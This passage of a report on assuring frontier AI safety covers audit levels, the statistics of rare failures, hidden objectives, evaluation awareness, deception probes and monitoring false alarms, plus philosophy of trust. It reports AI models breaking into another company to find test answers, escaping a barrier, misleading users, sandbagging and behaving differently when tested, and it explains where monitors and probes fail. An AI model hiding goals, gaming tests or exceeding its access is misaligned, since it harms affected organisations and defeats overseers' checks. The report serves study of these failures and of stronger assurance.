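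When the argument rests on safeguards, they must work against people who can change their methods. If a filter misses one dangerous request in a thousand, a patient user may get through by rewording the request a thousand times. Gomez and colleagues note that filters and refusals have measurable failure rates, and that confidence in them declines as attackers improve. These safeguards also do not stop someone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and running it without filters. The developer therefore needs a second argument about its security, which an inability argument would not require.

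Buhl and colleagues describe other arguments a developer could make. The developer might argue that the model can be relied on not to cause harm even though it is able to, or that other AI systems have judged it safe. In 2024, they found no well-established methods for supporting any argument other than inability. Arguments that depend on the model's good behaviour are particularly hard to support because a model might behave well only when it is being tested.

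Gomez and colleagues reported that by December 2025, frontier models had crossed their developers' thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the developers had responded with stronger protections. For those models, developers can no longer rely on the best-established kind of safety case in that area.

Some engineers criticise safety cases in general, arguing that they can create false confidence because good ones are very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Even a weak case has one practical advantage over a set of test results, because a critic can point to the step that fails.

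### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two competent auditors might reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Accountants deal with this by offering two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to give a positive opinion that a statement is sound. For limited assurance, they do less work and report only whether they found anything that suggested a material misstatement.

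Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, the auditor checks more directly and takes less on trust. The level describes the auditor's confidence in the conclusion and is not a safety score, so an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are poor. The cost figures below are the paper's loose estimates.

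| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a system through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the paperwork; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
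| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The full inner workings of every model; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring or with the hardware supply chain |
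| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, the hardware itself and short-notice inspections | Almost nothing beyond well-studied cryptography and the design of the checks | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system and the company's decisions about it. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, does some red-teaming, reads the company's documents and interviews key staff about who reports to whom. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor may catch an obvious gap between a company's policy and its documents, but would struggle to catch a lie. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions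 would not call such a light engagement an audit.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather directly. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, which can reveal whether it published only the flattering results. They look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They also check that the model under audit is the one the public is using, and compare records of past decisions with the official procedure. These checks would expose carelessness in the areas they sample, but a company that hid a second set of systems could still deceive the auditors.

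AAL-3 covers the whole company. Auditors review major decisions as the company makes them and check records of computing power for undisclosed training runs. They can't accept payment from the company, and the certification they issue lapses automatically when something important changes. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-3 auditor to detect most concealment, but admit that a very sceptical outsider would still not rely on the result when the stakes were very high.

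AAL-4 is for outsiders such as a rival government that wants proof that a developer is keeping to an international agreement. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check the same claims. They would inspect sites without warning, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. Their conclusion should hold up even if a well-funded company is trying hard to cheat.

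In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 to be the peak of current practice. They counted the work behind METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at that level. Anthropic had claimed a very low but not negligible risk that two of its models, acting on their own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of its report.

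Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of 2026 if companies invested in common methods and ways to protect their secrets. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but called both dates uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

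The levels extend from single systems to whole companies because an auditor can be right about a system and wrong about the company that runs it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor conducting an AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public models in June 2026 could have judged them correctly and still missed the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. An auditor can also be misled when a company changes a filter after the audit or connects a well-behaved model to tools that make it dangerous. A company may also protect its public product well but leave its training computers exposed.

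Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier developers make a major release about every 110 days, so a company could replace a model before an AAL-2 audit of it was finished. Findings about how a company makes decisions stay relevant for longer, but they are less direct evidence of what its newest model can do.

The levels also combine aspects of an audit, such as access and time, that don't always increase together. On its two visits to AI companies in 2026, METR had some kinds of access that an AAL-1 auditor would not have, because its staff worked on site and saw internal systems. But one person did the red-teaming at Anthropic, and the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, where they could not query the model involved in the intrusion. Neither visit clearly matches one level. An auditor who announces a level should therefore also state the access, the time and the number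 of people involved. Otherwise, a company could advertise the most thorough part of an audit that was limited in other ways.

### What "independently tested" could mean

A company could use the phrase "independently tested" after any of the work described here. An outside firm may have run one set of questions through the public API, or red-teamers may have attacked the model for a week. A customer might think the phrase covers the whole company when the testers saw only one version of one model, which the company may have since changed. If the company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the phrase may mean that it has met the code's requirement to have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations. The company could also use the phrase after an AAL-2 audit, though the phrase would understate the work involved.

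"Independently tested" also leaves out the result. Charnock and colleagues say a company and its assessor could disclose nothing, the fact that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report. "Independently tested" discloses only that a review took place, so a company could print it truthfully even if the testers had found a serious danger. METR disclosed more than this when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, writing that it agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. That gave readers a reason to accept the claim about Claude Opus 4.6 and to ask for better evidence about the next model.

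## What testing can and cannot prove

Tests are best at showing that a model can do something. A single break-in to a practice network proves that a model is capable of it, without any statistics. But most safety claims are that a model will almost never do some harmful thing, or that it lacks some property altogether. Tests that find no problems support these claims less than people tend to assume, and we can calculate how much less with simple arithmetic.

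### Rare failures

Suppose a tester runs n trials of a model and sees no failures. If the trials are independent and the model has the same chance p of failing each time, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for p is the value that gives a clean record a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Drug safety specialists use this bound for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

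After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. At that rate, a model used a billion times would fail about 300,000 times. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test record alone can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion trials without a failure.

Real tests are often much smaller. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often nine models misled users about everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase, when something put pressure on the model partway through. Claude Opus 5 misled nobody in the 472 runs that reached a clear verdict. By the 3/n rule, its true rate on such tasks could still be as high as 0.64%, or about one run in 157. That limit is slightly too low, because the researchers built their 477 tasks by varying 257 originals, so the runs were not fully independent.

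Asking each question only once can also hide rare failures, because a model's answers vary at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. These models are far behind the frontier, so the percentages don't carry over, but any model whose answers vary at random can have the same problem.

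Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure such rates with fewer samples. They adjust a copy of the model internally so that harmful answers become more common, sample from the copy, and then correct for the adjustment mathematically. With 500 samples they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's inner workings, which most outside testers don't have. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries.

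### What aircraft software taught engineers

Safety engineers faced this problem decades ago. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure would still be too few for a good estimate of the rate.

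Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated that if a program runs without failure for a time t₀, an observer with no earlier opinion about it should put the chance that it survives a further time t at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, this observer should give the program a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer who concludes from the same test that the program will probably run for a million hours must have more or less believed that already.

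Most of the confidence must therefore come from outside the test, such as from knowledge of the design or the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good record helps less than people hope. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe models in a row, the sixth would have a six-in-seven chance of being safe. Even this assumes that the sixth model resembles the others, which is doubtful when each new model is meant to do things the last one couldn't.

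Fixing a fault weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because the repair may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. Developers of frontier models face the same difficulty, because retraining a model to remove one bad behaviour may change others.

AI testers do have the advantage of scale. Butler and Finelli assumed that a tester could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive flight system, but an AI company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so a million trials may be affordable. In practice, though, another AI model will usually have to judge the results, and it will make mistakes too. If it overlooks some failures, the record will show fewer failures than occurred.

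### Why test prompts are not a random sample

The 3/n bound applies only to the kind of use the trials represent. A pollster can estimate a national vote from a few thousand people by choosing them at random. Testers of AI models mostly write their own prompts or take them from published sets, and nobody knows how these compare with what millions of users will type. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no method for predicting reliability in one environment from results in another.

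Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a similar point about AI in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. If a model gets 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions right, a tester can predict its score on other questions from the same set, but not on real tasks, which don't come from a set. Even rewording a request can matter. Angell and colleagues found that doing so, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

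Some users also look for failures on purpose. These attackers try many approaches and keep the ones that work, so they may see a far higher failure rate than ordinary users do. A random sample of real conversations would solve part of the sampling problem, but it can be collected only after people start using the model. Even then, next month's users may connect the model to tools that this month's users did not have.

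Low scores on dangerous tasks need similar caution. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The low score was mostly due to the weaker supporting software in the first test. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but can never rule out that it has more.

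For misuse, they accept a weaker standard. Testers need only be better than the attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. This is more realistic when the attackers are novices than when they are a foreign intelligence service. It also depends on the company keeping the model secure, because attackers who steal it can work on it as freely as the testers can.

### Hidden objectives

Some claims are about what a model is like inside. A hidden objective is a goal that a model has picked up in training and conceals from the people who oversee it. A model with one might behave well in every test, so the number of clean trials is a poor guide. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a better one:

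P(objective | pass) = P(pass | objective) × P(objective) ÷ P(pass)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Nobody knows the real figure. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the objective. If 95% of those 100 pass a test, and 99% of the other 900 do, then 986 models pass, and 95 of them have the objective. A pass therefore lowers the estimate only from 10% to 9.6%. If only 5% of the models with the objective would pass, a pass lowers it to 0.6%.

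| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the objective that pass | 95% | 5% |
| Models without it that pass | 99% | 99% |
| Chance of an objective after a pass | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| Chance of an objective after a fail | 36% | 91% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the difference between the two pass rates. Someone who knows only that a model passed, and that almost all honest models pass, can't tell which test the company used. One reason to keep running weak tests is that a failure is still informative. Repeated passes on the weak test lower the estimate only slowly. Ten passes would lower it to 6.9% if the results were independent, but they may not be, because whatever lets a model pass once could let it pass again.

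An assurance report should state how often its tests catch models that have the problem they test for. Researchers can measure this by deliberately training hidden objectives into models and counting how often the tests find them. That rate may not hold for objectives that arise by accident, which could be easier or harder to find.

### Telling a test from real use

The two pass rates would move closer together if models with hidden objectives behaved better whenever they recognised a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench*, by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at AISI, asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting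 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors. All 12 are older than the best models of December 2026.

These scores probably overstate what a model would notice unprompted, because Li and colleagues asked the question directly. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoided both problems by examining the internal activity of six open-weight models. In all six, that activity differed detectably between test prompts and ordinary ones.

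A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%. The gap is the difference in how often a model goes along with requests in different settings. In another study it cites, models that said they were in a test behaved much as usual. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model misbehaves because it believes nothing real is at stake. This is a practical concern, because Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation before they broke into real systems.

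The evidence shows that evaluators can't assume frontier models behave the same way outside tests as in them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. However, the evidence does not show that frontier models routinely fake good behaviour in tests.

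### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base a criticism of AI law and policy on these difficulties. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. Such a claim may still be true. METR judged that the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report was right but the evidence for it was inadequate, which fits this definition well.

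Their second idea is the audit gap, the difference between the access a rule assumes independent verifiers have and the access they actually have. They rank access in five levels, from lowest to highest: questioning the model, also reading company documents, seeing part of the model's internal activity, having the complete model and its training data, and inspection by a state with legal powers.

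Seth and Sankarapu then rate 21 laws, voluntary standards and other policy documents. Green means that verifiers routinely have the access they need, amber means that special arrangements could close the gap, and red means that the necessary access is not in use at any scale. Sixteen are amber, three are red and one has no colour. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, is partly green because tests can measure most of what it requires.

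The ratings deserve less weight than the argument behind them. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text. They refer to four red entries, but their table has three, apparently because they double-counted SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. They also rate the United Arab Emirates' AI strategy amber without recording a level of access for it.

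A larger problem is that Seth and Sankarapu give Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 the same access code, for questioning the model and reading documents, but rate the gap amber for the first and red for the second. By their own definition, SB 53 should have little or no gap, since outsiders can often get that kind of access. They rate it red because such evidence can't verify that a model has no hidden objective. But SB 53 requires companies to report how they assess catastrophic risks, which is much less than proving the absence of a hidden objective. They concede that some of the gap may be deliberate, because regulators often settle for a sound process when they can't get proof of the result.

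The ratings are also based on the access that verifiers routinely had in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which could change some ratings if it becomes normal practice. Better access would not by itself give evaluators a reliable way to find a hidden objective.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests, which cover only what a model does, are enough for many claims, including limits on bias, robustness against a specified set of inputs, and the presence of a capability. They also accept such tests for narrow limits on capability, where Barnett and Thiergart would disagree. Seth and Sankarapu consider these tests insufficient for showing that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

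Their reason is that a model hiding an objective and a model without one can produce identical test results. If both kinds of model pass at the same rate, then by Bayes' rule a pass doesn't change the estimated probability that a model is hiding an objective. Behavioural tests can still be useful against hidden objectives, though "cannot verify" might suggest otherwise. Passing a test that reliably catches planted objectives would lower the estimate considerably, though never to zero. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if evaluators began to catch hidden objectives routinely by behaviour alone.

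### Evidence from inside the model

One response is to examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. A linear probe is a simple statistical classifier that researchers train on this activity to recognise something, such as a lie. Seth and Sankarapu take their main figures from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They report that the paper's probes separated honest from deceptive answers with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, and caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They propose a pilot scheme in which any probe offered as evidence must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95.

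A later result shows why that minimum would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to spot false statements in agents' reports, and it reached an AUROC of 0.979. When they set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of innocent turns, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. The runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If errors were independent, a 5% rate would produce at least one false alarm in more than half of honest runs of that length.

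This was a hard setting for a probe. Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a smaller open-weight model and probed that model rather than the Gemini models that had written the reports, so the probe could not pick up information held only in the Gemini models. The sample of thirty-seven cases was also small.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) had more success with larger probes and far more training data. In one experiment, two models denied having the same goal, but only one was telling the truth, so nobody could have told them apart by reading the answers. The probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones. If those rates held for hidden objectives in general, a pass would lower a 10% estimate to about 0.7%, nearly as far as the strong test in the example.

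These results may not hold in a real audit, because the researchers had planted the goal and knew which question to ask, whereas an auditor would have to guess what a model might be hiding. Hollinsworth and colleagues look only for statements that the model believes are false, so they would miss statements that are true but misleading. They also mention that an earlier team's probes failed in the same setting. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that no single probe worked well for every kind of deception, and that the wording of the instructions used with a probe explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. An auditor could get a very different result from the same model by choosing different wording, so someone other than the developer should make such choices before the test begins.

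Probes seem a useful addition to behavioural tests, especially where two models would give the same answer for different reasons. They can't yet support a claim that a frontier model has no hidden objective, and most outside evaluators still lack the access to run them.

### Monitoring and false alarms

Companies can also monitor what a model does after release. An automated monitor checks the model's work, or its internal activity, and flags anything suspicious for review. This covers real use, so testers no longer have to guess what users will ask. It can also catch failures too rare to turn up in a test.

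When deception is rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, and the monitor catches 95% of deceptive conversations while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In a million conversations, 100 are deceptive and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

The table applies the same monitor to two of the deception rates that Zhang and colleagues measured.

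| Share of conversations that are deceptive | Real alarms per million | False alarms per million | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8%, as for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 236,000 | 7,500 | 97% |
| 1.7%, as for GPT-6 Astra | 16,400 | 9,800 | 63% |
| 0.01%, assumed | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Zhang and colleagues designed their tasks to tempt models into deception, so deception is probably much rarer in ordinary use. A company could therefore test a monitor on a benchmark like this one, find that nearly every alarm was real, and discover after release that hardly any were, even though the monitor was working as well as before.

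A second check can filter out many false alarms. If the company sent all 10,094 alarms in the example to a slower reviewer with the same error rates, about 190 would remain, and nearly half of those would be real. This estimate holds only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Staff can manage 190 cases, but they may stop reading alarms carefully if they find 99 false ones for every real one. An auditor should ask how many alarms the staff investigated as well as how many the monitor raised.

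Monitoring may raise the alarm too late when a single action can do serious damage. It also provides no evidence when the company is deciding whether to release the model.

### Narrower claims

Companies can make their claims easier to verify by claiming less. A company could state that reviewers examined a random sample of 30,000 agent runs from October and found no attempt to attack another organisation, rather than that its agents would never attack one. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of one attempt in 10,000 runs, provided the reviewers miss nothing. Another team could repeat the work on a fresh sample. But the claim covers only October, and that limit would still allow 1,000 attempts in ten million runs.

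Seth and Sankarapu want laws to separate claims that tests can settle from claims about the absence of hidden properties, and to require different evidence for each. This would stop a company from answering a question about hidden objectives with a good score on a bias test. It would also force lawmakers to admit that adequate evidence is not yet available for some of the properties they care about most.

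Littlewood and Strigini similarly advised engineers to design the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reliability had to come from separate protection. An AI company could follow this approach by running an agent where it can do little harm and seeking assurance about the barriers around it, which are usually simpler to test than the model.

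The barriers need real testing, as OpenAI learned in July when its models broke out of one. An assessor also can't just multiply the failure rates of two protections. Two protections that each fail once in 10,000 attempts will fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli found that engineers could not justify that assumption even for programs written by separate teams. A company that uses one copy of a model to monitor another has even less reason to assume independence, because both copies may miss the same problems.

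## Trust, trustworthiness and a regime built on trust

Tests, probes and monitors all leave some of the risk from a frontier model unmeasured. Anyone who relies on the model, or could be harmed by it, therefore has to take something on trust. Philosophers have mostly studied trust between people. According to *Trust*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them would accept that people can trust institutions or robots only if that trust shares important features with trust between people.

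### What it means to trust

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), defined trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". A babysitter cannot look after a child without also being in a position to harm the child. Parents who hire one accept this and are confident that she won't do so. In Baier's fuller version, one person trusts another with something valuable and leaves the other some discretion over how to care for it.

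That discretion has limits. Baier writes that a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however good her intentions. AI agents can overstep too. OpenAI's models broke into another company to look for the answers to a test they were supposed to take.

Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he didn't walk for their benefit. By this reasoning, a customer relies on an AI model much as the neighbours relied on Kant, but the company that promised to keep the model under control can betray the customer.

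Baier later explained in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997) that people can accept vulnerability without deliberately choosing to. This matters for frontier AI because most of the people a failure could hurt never agreed to the risk. But people can be exposed to a risk without trusting whoever creates it. Hugging Face was vulnerable to a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and had no chance to decide whether to trust OpenAI with it.

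Russell Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) bases trust on interest instead of goodwill. On his account, one person can trust another who values their relationship and so has a selfish reason to consider the first person's interests. This applies easily to companies. An AI developer that wants a hospital to renew its contract has a reason to protect patients' records.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Hardin's account with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He looks after their other interests but can ignore their interest in not being objectified, because they don't know he is objectifying them. Hardin's account seems to make him trustworthy, but the women would disagree. A developer's interest in keeping its customers has the same weakness. It is a reason to fix faults that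 customers would notice, but a much weaker reason to fix the ones they wouldn't, or to protect people who aren't customers.

Baier's account is also difficult to apply to companies, because outsiders can rarely tell whether executives mean well. For AI policy, it may matter less whether a company keeps its promises out of goodwill or self-interest than whether its motive gives it a reason to keep the particular promise and is likely to last.

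### When trust is warranted

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust everyone else, rather than simply to trust more. The investors who lost their savings in Bernard Madoff's fraud should have trusted him less. O'Neill judges whether someone is trustworthy in a given matter by their competence, honesty and reliability, and a company can have one of these without the others. There is no sign that Anthropic was dishonest when it reported three intrusions in July 2026, but its search had missed a fourth.

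People can also trust the right party by luck. The Encyclopedia calls trust "justified" when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and "well-grounded" when the trusted party is trustworthy. METR thought the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report was right but the evidence in it was inadequate. If METR was correct, a reader who accepted the report based on that evidence had trust that was well-grounded but not justified.

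Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) apply similar ideas to AI in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They describe trust as believing that a system will keep to a particular contract, such as giving accurate diagnoses, and accepting vulnerability to what it does. The trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One way to check is to imagine a worse system and ask whether the person would trust it less. A customer won over by a chatbot's pleasant manner would trust a worse but equally pleasant one just as much. The same is nearly true of a customer reassured by a weak test that 95% of models with a hidden objective would pass.

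Surveys measure how much trust people have, but they can't show whether it is warranted. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of the American public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among the AI experts surveyed, 55% gave the same answer, so the public's distrust probably doesn't come only from knowing too little. The paper also cites a worldwide survey in which fewer than half of respondents trust AI systems. In September 2026, Nguyen wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that mistrust was at an all-time high. A company could try to improve these figures with advertising, but on O'Neill's view it should give people better reasons to trust it.

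### Trusting the model, the developer, the assessor and the regulator

People who say that they trust AI, or don't, could have several different things in mind.

| Object of trust | What people trust it to do | What would be good grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Perform a task correctly and stay within it | Tests on that task, judged by people who would notice mistakes |
| Developer | Test honestly, keep its models contained and report problems | A record that outsiders have checked, and penalties for lying |
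| Assessor | Find problems and report them | Skill, access and freedom to publish bad news |
| Regulator | Set sensible limits and enforce them | Published reasons, expert staff and a history of acting on violations |

Suppose a hospital wants to use a frontier model to summarise doctors' notes. Its clinicians compare 3,000 randomly chosen summaries with the original notes and find no dangerous errors. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such errors on similar notes is probably below one in 1,000. If the hospital considers that rate acceptable, it has good reason to trust the model with this task. But the test provides no evidence about whether the developer can keep its unreleased models from attacking other companies.

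The hospital could also be right to trust the developer and not the model. If the developer warns that the model often miscalculates drug doses, the hospital should believe the warning and not use the model to calculate them.

An assessor can deserve more trust than the company it examines, and a regulator can be harder to judge than either. Nguyen reports that the White House runs a voluntary process for evaluating advanced models for cyber risks but has refused to disclose much about it. The testers may be excellent, but the public has little basis for deciding whether to trust the process.

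### Whether checking creates trust or replaces it

The Encyclopedia suggests that, perhaps beyond a certain threshold, the more we monitor and constrain someone, the less we trust them. For example, parents who watch the babysitter through a camera trust her less than parents who don't. If outsiders could see everything an AI company did and stop any of it, they would not need to trust the company.

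No auditor can see that much, but one who reads 200 of a company's 10,000 decision records, chosen at random, no longer needs to trust the company about those 200. If they are in order, the auditor also has better grounds for trusting the company about the other 9,800. Checking therefore replaces trust for the records the auditor reads and can create warranted trust in the rest.

This assumes that the auditor learns something. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, questioned this in *The Audit Society* (1997), his study of how auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors often could not judge the quality of the work, so they examined the organisation's systems for controlling quality. Organisations then worked to produce the records that auditors wanted to see. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" because they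 could comfort the public without revealing much about the work.

An AI audit could become a ritual if the auditor confirmed that a safety committee met and kept minutes but never asked whether the committee had changed a decision. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A useful sign that an audit is more than a ritual is that it sometimes finds problems, as METR's red-teaming of Anthropic's monitoring systems did.

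The American sociologist Susan Shapiro described a different problem in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987). People who can't watch those acting for them appoint guardians, such as auditors and regulators, to do the watching. But they can't watch the guardians either, so each guardian seems to need another.

This regress would be hopeless if every guardian had the same motives as the party it guards against. A developer that finds a dangerous fault a week before a launch could lose a great deal by reporting it. An outside assessor would lose much less, as long as the developer doesn't control its income, and might improve its reputation by finding the fault. Adding the assessor therefore moves the public's trust to a party with less reason to mislead. Guardians can also check one another, so the system doesn't depend on a final guardian who is perfectly honest. An employee can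 expose a careless auditor, and a second laboratory can repeat the auditor's tests. At some point, another layer of checking will cost more than the deception it is likely to catch, and it is reasonable to stop there.

### What would make a trust-based regime stable

In a trust-based regime, developers keep discretion over safety because others accept their word, their record or the findings of those who check them. The White House accord is an example. A law that made every developer hire an auditor would still create a trust-based regime if the developers went on deciding which models were safe enough to release. If a regulator made those decisions, the regime would no longer be based on trust, at least not on trust in the developers.

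Such a regime is stable if people would still have good grounds for trusting it after a bad incident, a change of management, or the discovery that a competitor was cheating. This is a stricter test than whether the public stays calm, since people may stay calm only because nobody has told them what happened. Baier suggests that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it. Trust that depends on companies keeping their incidents quiet probably wouldn't survive that.

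Trust can outlast a serious failure if it is based on how a regime handles failures rather than on a clean record. People keep flying after a crash partly because independent investigators publish the causes. In the AI incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed intrusions by their models, but Anthropic at first overlooked one. An observer could reasonably come away with more confidence in the companies' candour and less in their ability to notice what their models were doing.

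A change of management matters because companies can undo most of their internal safety arrangements without asking anyone. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety work. The companies may have had good reasons for any of these decisions. But someone who trusted a company because of the people on its safety team would have to decide again whether to trust it when those people left. A commitment in a contract or a law stays in force until somebody changes it, and outsiders can usually see the change.

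A competitor who cheats can put honest ones at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers each gain 4 if both take care over safety. If only one takes care, it loses its customers to the other and gains nothing. A developer that cuts corners gains 3 whatever the other does. If a developer thinks its rival will take care with probability p, taking care is worth 4p on average, which is more than 3 only if p is above 75%. Two developers who would both prefer to be careful may therefore both cut corners because neither is confident enough that the other will take care.

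Game theorists call this an assurance game. Some evidence suggests the leading developers are in one. According to Nguyen, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed on 12 September 2026 that the industry needed to slow down, or "pace", its development. Companies in an assurance game would say this, but so would a company that hoped its rivals would slow down first. If a developer gains most by cutting corners while its rival is careful, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Developers then need some penalty for cheating as well as evidence about their rivals.

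### The market for lemons

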